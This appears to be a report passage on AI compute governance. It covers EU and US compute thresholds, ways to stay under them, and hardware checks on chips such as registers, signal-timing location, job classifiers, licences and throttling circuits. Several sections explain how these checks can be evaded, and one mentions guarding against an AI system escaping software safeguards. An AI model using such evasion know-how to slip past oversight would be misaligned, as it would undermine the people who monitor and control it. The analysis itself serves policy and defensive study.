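By the same paper's figures, the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months, a rate of tenfold growth in 20 months, so more and more models cross a fixed threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

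The Commission has to adjust the threshold when technological changes require it, and can do so without a new law. Some experts recommend raising it to 10²⁶ floating-point operations. If training runs keep growing at the same pace, the EU would then be back in its present position in less than two years.

Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, so capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports thresholds, concedes that such progress would soon make any fixed number outdated. Raising the EU threshold would exempt models that are no longer exceptional, but as algorithms improve it would also exempt increasingly capable ones.

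### What a count of training compute misses

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, made one of the best-known cases against compute thresholds in 2024. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also argues that thresholds do not account for what developers can do with a model after training.

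In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one, and the legal count can leave out most of the compute that contributed to the small model. For example, if a developer generates a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B and trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them, generating the text takes 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP and training the small model takes 4.8 × 10²². If the text stays private, both count in the EU, but together they come to less than a tenth of the higher threshold. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama do not count. The small model would be weaker than Llama, but probably better than one would expect from its counted compute.

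Pistillo and Villalobos, cited by Ansari, identified four ways to build a frontier model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using much more compute at inference. The Commission's rules already cover much of the first three, because a developer who builds on existing weights must count the compute that produced them. The rules do not cover the fourth, since a model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, and none of that compute counts once the model is on the market. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that covering such gains would stretch the AI Act's wording "quite far".

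Ansari suggests that using more computation during inference might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP reach performance that would otherwise require 10²⁶. The extra computation would be small for a few important questions but very large for a popular service. If every answer from DeepSeek's 2025 fleet had taken a hundred times as much computation, the company would have needed roughly 180,000 GPUs instead of 1,814. Limits on chips would still affect such a service, even if a training threshold did not.

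Small specialised models are a more serious gap. The EU's thresholds cover only general-purpose models, and the Commission gives examples of chess and weather models that fall outside the rules even though training them took ten times as much compute as the lower threshold. A model that can only design proteins would presumably fall outside them too. The revoked US order had a separate threshold for biology, but training AlphaFold 2 took less compute than even that.

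### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these objections and argue for a limited role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), drawing on Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), describes thresholds as an "initial filter" that identifies models that may pose a high risk, so that regulators can examine those models more closely. Training compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until training is at least partly done.

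*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". It supports using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny, but opposes using it directly for high-stakes decisions, such as whether a risk is acceptable.

The EU's rules fit this defence well. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, and can contest the classification. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold if it learns of the model. SB 53 fits less well because it has no designation procedure, so a model below 10²⁶ FLOP is outside its rules for frontier models, however capable it is.

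### Rules for inference

Ansari proposes adding rules for the use of models. *Beyond Training* sorts twenty possible mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to practical use. One of them checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have a technical basis in commercial products, but Ansari's top rating requires only that the underlying technology is in use somewhere, not that a regulator could rely on it. The mechanisms work if the company running the model cooperates, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into the model.

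The ratings also depend partly on judgement. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person independently rated seven of the twenty. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two.

Ansari also points out that it is harder to check who uses a model than who trains one. A provider can identify a customer that reserves thousands of GPUs for months, but an inference service receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. Monitoring these requests would also reveal much more about individual users. If people run an open-weight model on their own hardware, there is no provider to monitor them.

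### A treaty with much lower limits

In 2025, Scher and co-authors proposed an international agreement that would go much further than any existing law. As Rahman describes it, the agreement would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. Developers could train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but only under monitoring. Owners would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

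Two standard servers with eight H100s each would stay just within the registration limit. Two Rubin chips would exceed it if H100-equivalents are calculated from peak 8-bit speed, as is usual, but it would take four or five using the 16-bit speed in the table above. At the speed used above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the range that requires monitoring and five years to reach the ban threshold. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, finds in a modelling study that limits on cluster size alone would not prevent distributed training above the ban threshold, and recommends memory thresholds as well.

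The treaty would have banned training DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, both released in 2024. It would have allowed, under monitoring, the training of Llama 3 8B, which runs on a laptop and took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

The filter defence does not justify a ban like this, because exceeding the limit would end a project instead of starting a review. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* offers a different argument for a ban. Tests for dangerous abilities can miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, so a government that waits for test results may act too late. On this view, banning many harmless models is acceptable if it stops a catastrophic one. Whether that is right depends mostly on how likely one thinks such a catastrophe is, which a FLOP count does not measure. A limit lower than the EU's would stay effective for longer as algorithms improve. But if the compute needed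 for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fall below the treaty's limit in less than seven years.

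## Checking how chips are used

Developers report their own training compute, and cloud customers can hide their computations from the provider. A regulator or treaty partner who wants independent evidence can choose from many checks, but those that work today mostly show where chips are and how busy they are. Few methods for showing what a chip has calculated have moved beyond the design stage.

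In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, needing research and development (R&D), or speculative. The table gives the ratings for the main ones.

| Check | Whose help it needs | Rating | What it reveals about lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | the owner | deployable now | the equipment on the site |
| Power monitoring | the site or its electricity supplier | deployable now, but coarse | when a site is busy |
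| Classifying jobs | the cloud provider | deployable now if the provider cooperates | type and timing of jobs |
| Chip register | makers, sellers and owners | near-term | who owns how many chips |
| Location by signal timing | the maker, and an owner who keeps the chip online | near-term | rough location |
| Signed usage reports | the maker | needs R&D | amount of computation |
| Proof of which software ran | the maker and the user | needs R&D | the software, but not necessarily the data |
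| Re-running samples of a job | the developer | needs R&D | possibly weights and training data |
| Licences and off-switches | the maker | needs R&D | who applied for a licence |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and "deployable now" can mean that only a working prototype exists.

### Registers and inspections

A chip register would give every advanced chip an identifier and record its owners from the factory to the scrapyard. The treaty that Scher and co-authors proposed would need something like this to register clusters. Chips would be easiest to register at the factory, because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023. After that, owners would have to report every sale, move and breakdown.

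The Megaspeed case shows how incomplete today's records are. NVIDIA says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors that November, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that the Megaspeed sales NVIDIA disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short. A register might have shown who sold those chips. Megaspeed says it follows export law, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List of restricted companies on 23 November 2026.

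Inspectors can compare a register with the machines on site, and a random sample is enough. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for n of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 200 of 10,000 chips are missing, an inspector who checks 150 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors have to visit with little warning, or the owner could borrow chips for the day. Inspections take a lot of staff and don't cover the time between visits. Inspectors count physical chips, so dividing a GPU into slices doesn't affect the count, but the count also doesn't show which customers rent the slices.

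### Power and satellite images

Data centres already meter their electricity, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared site. But training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used only about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. About 15 servers with eight H100s each draw that much power, a normal load for an office building.

Estimating computation from a site's power use requires knowing which chips it runs. Per kilowatt, a server with eight B300s can do about two thirds more 8-bit operations per second than one with eight H100s. Climate simulations and financial models can also draw high power for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies such work as AI training. A site's meter also measures the combined power use of all its customers, whether or not they share GPUs.

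### Timing a signal

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. With T for the total time, p for the time the chip needs to sign and c for the speed of light:

distance ≤ c × (T − p) ÷ 2

The time a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean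 that the cable follows an indirect route.

The signature prevents another computer from answering for the chip, unless someone extracts the key. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, points to working prototypes on H100s. Google may already do something similar. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its TPUs to protect them from theft.

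Trade associations object that nobody has validated the method at global scale. That fairly describes the evidence, but testing the method at that scale would require deploying it. Sharing a GPU complicates the method little because all the partitions are in the same place, though the provider's software would have to respond on behalf of the whole chip. The chip's location also doesn't show where the people renting it are.

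### NVIDIA's tracking software

In December 2025, NVIDIA presented its Fleet Intelligence software as an optional tool for monitoring GPUs and stressed that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. A small program on each server collects data about the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. On newer chips, the service also checks a signed report from each GPU against NVIDIA's reference records, to confirm that the chip is genuine and its software intact. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), this check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on the older Hopper generation.

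On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US must use the software. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). If those chips were all B300s, their combined computing power would equal about one percent of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

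EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the location check as using server data and signal delays, but TecnoAndroid notes that NVIDIA has not given the exact method or a timetable. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA also plans to inspect sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties.

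The software runs on a server that the owner controls. An honest provider can use it to prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it. The missing reports help only if somebody knows which chips should be reporting and follows up.

### Telling training from other work

A cloud provider can often tell training from inference using records it already keeps. Classifiers trained on records that include the MIT Supercloud Dataset, from a university cluster, identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers used data on power, network traffic, processor use and memory bandwidth.

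Even a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time about both training runs and other jobs would produce many false alarms if large training runs are rare. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs, it would find 19 of them but also flag 49 of the other 980 jobs, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false. A regulator could use the alarms to decide whom to question, but would need other evidence before punishing anyone.

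Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on users who try to fool them. A developer could split a training run between providers, and Ansari cites a RAND calculation that BLOOM's training could be disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. A developer could also synchronise less often. INTELLECT-1, a model trained across several continents, synchronised only every 38 minutes, which leaves a classifier few of the regular gradient exchanges it could look for. Reinforcement learning is hard to classify even without deception, because it mixes text generation with training.

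Shared GPUs make classification harder. If seven customers use one chip, a reading of its total power combines all seven jobs, and time-slicing mixes their patterns similarly. The provider would need to measure each customer's use separately, which would reveal more about when each customer runs jobs and what kind they are.

### Signed usage reports

The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory traffic, link traffic and power use. In principle, the chip could add up its operations and sign the total with a secret key that NVIDIA builds in at the factory. But NVIDIA designed the counters for finding bugs, and somebody with access to the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) might be able to change them.

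FlexHEG, a proposal by Petrie and others, would put a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which would keep the count. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip. How much this design would slow the chip is still unknown.

Ansari cites a review that found no working prototype of such on-chip checks. He also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. On that estimate, work that began in April 2026 would give wide coverage between late 2031 and 2034.

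A count of operations for the whole chip would be of limited use on a shared GPU because it would combine every customer's work. The regulator would need a count for each partition and a reliable record of who used it and when. To compare a large run's total with a legal threshold, it would also need to know which chips worked together.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's data even from the provider that owns the machine. The customer's virtual machine runs in a protected part of the CPU that the provider's software cannot read. Before sending data to the GPU, the virtual machine requests an attestation, a signed report of the GPU's identity and firmware. If the report matches the GPU maker's records, the CPU and GPU set up a shared key and encrypt the data they exchange. The CPU can sign a similar report about the software in the virtual machine.

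A developer could use these reports to prove to a regulator that it ran a particular program, such as one that measures training compute or performs a safety test, without revealing the model's weights or training data. But the same encryption also keeps the cloud provider from seeing the computation, so the provider has only billing, power and traffic data. Confidential computing therefore helps a regulator only if customers supply the reports, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Even then, a report about one machine does not rule out an undeclared run on another.

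The cloud industry already sells confidential computing, but using it to verify a large training run is harder. Ansari, relying on Petrie and others, writes that the technology works on only one GPU at a time. NVIDIA had announced support for several GPUs in a later generation, so this limit may be out of date. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an earlier system for CPUs, and such systems generally do not claim to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. On a shared GPU, the customer needs both an attestation of the chip and proof that the provider has kept the customer's partition separate.

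### Recording a job and re-running parts of it

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. Each chip would record every snapshot's hash, a short number that changes if anything in the weights changes. Inspectors would collect these records from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show a training history that explains every hash. The inspectors could then re-run parts of that history to see whether the given data and code produce the next snapshot.

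Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s, and 3,250 of them are secretly training a model above the EU's higher threshold. By the formula for inspections, a random sample of 100 chips has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the 3,250. So inspectors would have a good chance of finding the run by visiting only 0.1 percent of the chips, provided that the snapshots are frequent enough and nobody has tampered with the records.

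Re-running only a sample of the training also reduces the computation needed for checks. If Meta had saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps while training Llama 3.1 405B, it would have had about 1,200 segments to check. Re-running 30 randomly chosen segments would take 2.5 percent of the original computation. If a tenth of all segments were fraudulent, this would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. But each full snapshot takes up 6.5 TB, so storing all of them would take nearly 8,000 TB. Rounding can also differ slightly between two honest runs, so inspectors have to allow small differences, which a cheat might exploit.

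Shavit's work built on Proof-of-Learning, an earlier method by Jia and others for proving that a developer trained a model. Neither method is ready for use in a treaty, and Shavit called for more work to make the checks secure and efficient. Inspectors would see valuable weights and data, so he suggested re-running the samples on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Shared GPUs would add many innocent records, each of which someone would have to explain, because a service like Aegaeon keeps loading different models onto the same chip.

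### Licences and speed limits in the chip

A chip with a built-in licence would stop or slow down unless an authority regularly renewed its permission to run. Petrie's design puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block has an allowance that shrinks with use, and it shuts off its circuit when the allowance reaches zero. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that must also resist attackers who disturb its voltage or measure its power use.

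RAND has described a milder proposal that would cut a chip to one percent of its performance when its licence expires. For an H100, that is about 10 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, a quarter of the measured speed of a Granite Rapids CPU.

Another idea is to limit connections between chips to less than 1 GB per second outside an approved group. In Llama's training, each GPU sent about 19 GB per step for data parallelism. At 1 GB per second, this traffic alone would have taken 19 seconds per step, while the whole step actually took six. With a method like DiLoCo that communicates only every hundredth step, it would average 0.19 seconds per step, as long as each group could hold a whole copy of the model. The limit would stop ordinary training across groups but probably not newer methods like DiLoCo.

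*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes circuits that slow AI work without stopping the chip. They are intended to guard against an AI system that escapes its software safeguards, as well as people who misuse it. The circuits would restrict either the L2 cache, which all of a GPU's processors share, or the rate at which each processor reads its own local memory.

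In a simulated A100, cutting the L2 cache to an eighth of its size slowed the main calculations of prefill by up to 80 percent and hardly affected decode. Making L2 eight times slower to respond slowed decode by 80 percent and left prefill almost unchanged. The circuits would need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, each storing one bit. Speeds settled within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond.

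Nobody has built this into a chip yet, and the design doesn't include a way to detect when an AI system has become dangerous. It could separate prefill from decode, but other programs that rely heavily on the same cache would slow down too. On a GPU with MIG, a chip maker might be able to slow a single partition because each has its own share of the cache. With time-slicing, the limit would have to switch on and off with each customer's turn. An operator who needs only the total output can make up for an 80 percent slowdown by using five times as many chips.

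### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a way to verify whether they have been diverted. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards.

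The bill does not require location tracking or a remote off-switch. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could rely on audits at the buyer's site instead, and that the bill only requires these to be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare. The department could require surprise visits in its rules, but the bill does not oblige it to.

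The bill had not become law by 1 December 2026. Negotiators had circulated parts of it for the annual defence bill, and both parties' House leaders supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain.

The industry has argued that the technology is not ready. Former congressional staff told Semafor that NVIDIA said in 2025 that a requirement to locate its chips was impossible. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could locate the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this, and Foster says it never put anything in writing. Still, NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it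 hard to argue that no useful check is possible. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify its licence before going online.

### Objections and replies

NVIDIA's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers. This is a strong objection to licences, because someone who stole the signing key or found a flaw could shut down thousands of chips at once. It is much weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to respond to a query. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that a draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

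NVIDIA also argued that users could easily fake a chip's location. Ansari answers that a check can be useful even if it can be beaten, provided that cheating costs a company more than complying. A government with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and change its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. A flaw planted at the factory would be more dangerous because it would affect every chip.

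The privacy objection applies mainly to checks that inspect a customer's computing work. A location check reveals little about that work. Egan and Heim suggested that providers could count chip-hours and raise an alert when the total nears a threshold, without looking at code or data. Treaty partners who want to know what a model was trained on would need far more information, and Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. Confidential computing can reduce the conflict, but it still requires trust in the chip's maker.

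Location checks are cheap by the available estimates. Infobae reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them in September to be the cheapest of the bill's options. But the Semiconductor Industry Association calls the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Chip makers would also have to pay for staff, customer support and investigations. On-chip licences and meters would cost more because they require new designs.

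Lost sales are the harder cost to estimate. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a congressman who voted in 1998 for strict export rules on satellites recalls that foreign makers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and writes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that Washington's frequent policy changes already give its partners reason not to depend on American technology.

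Defenders of the bill can reply that it lets the government choose on-site audits for buyers who keep their chips offline, and that foreign buyers have few alternatives while chips are scarce. The satellite example suggests that this shortage of alternatives may not last. Buyers also have more reason to fear some checks than others. A cloud company in Malaysia may accept a program that confirms its chips are in Malaysia, but it has much more reason to look for another supplier if a foreign government can switch them off. Giving several governments a joint veto over licences would reduce that fear, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.
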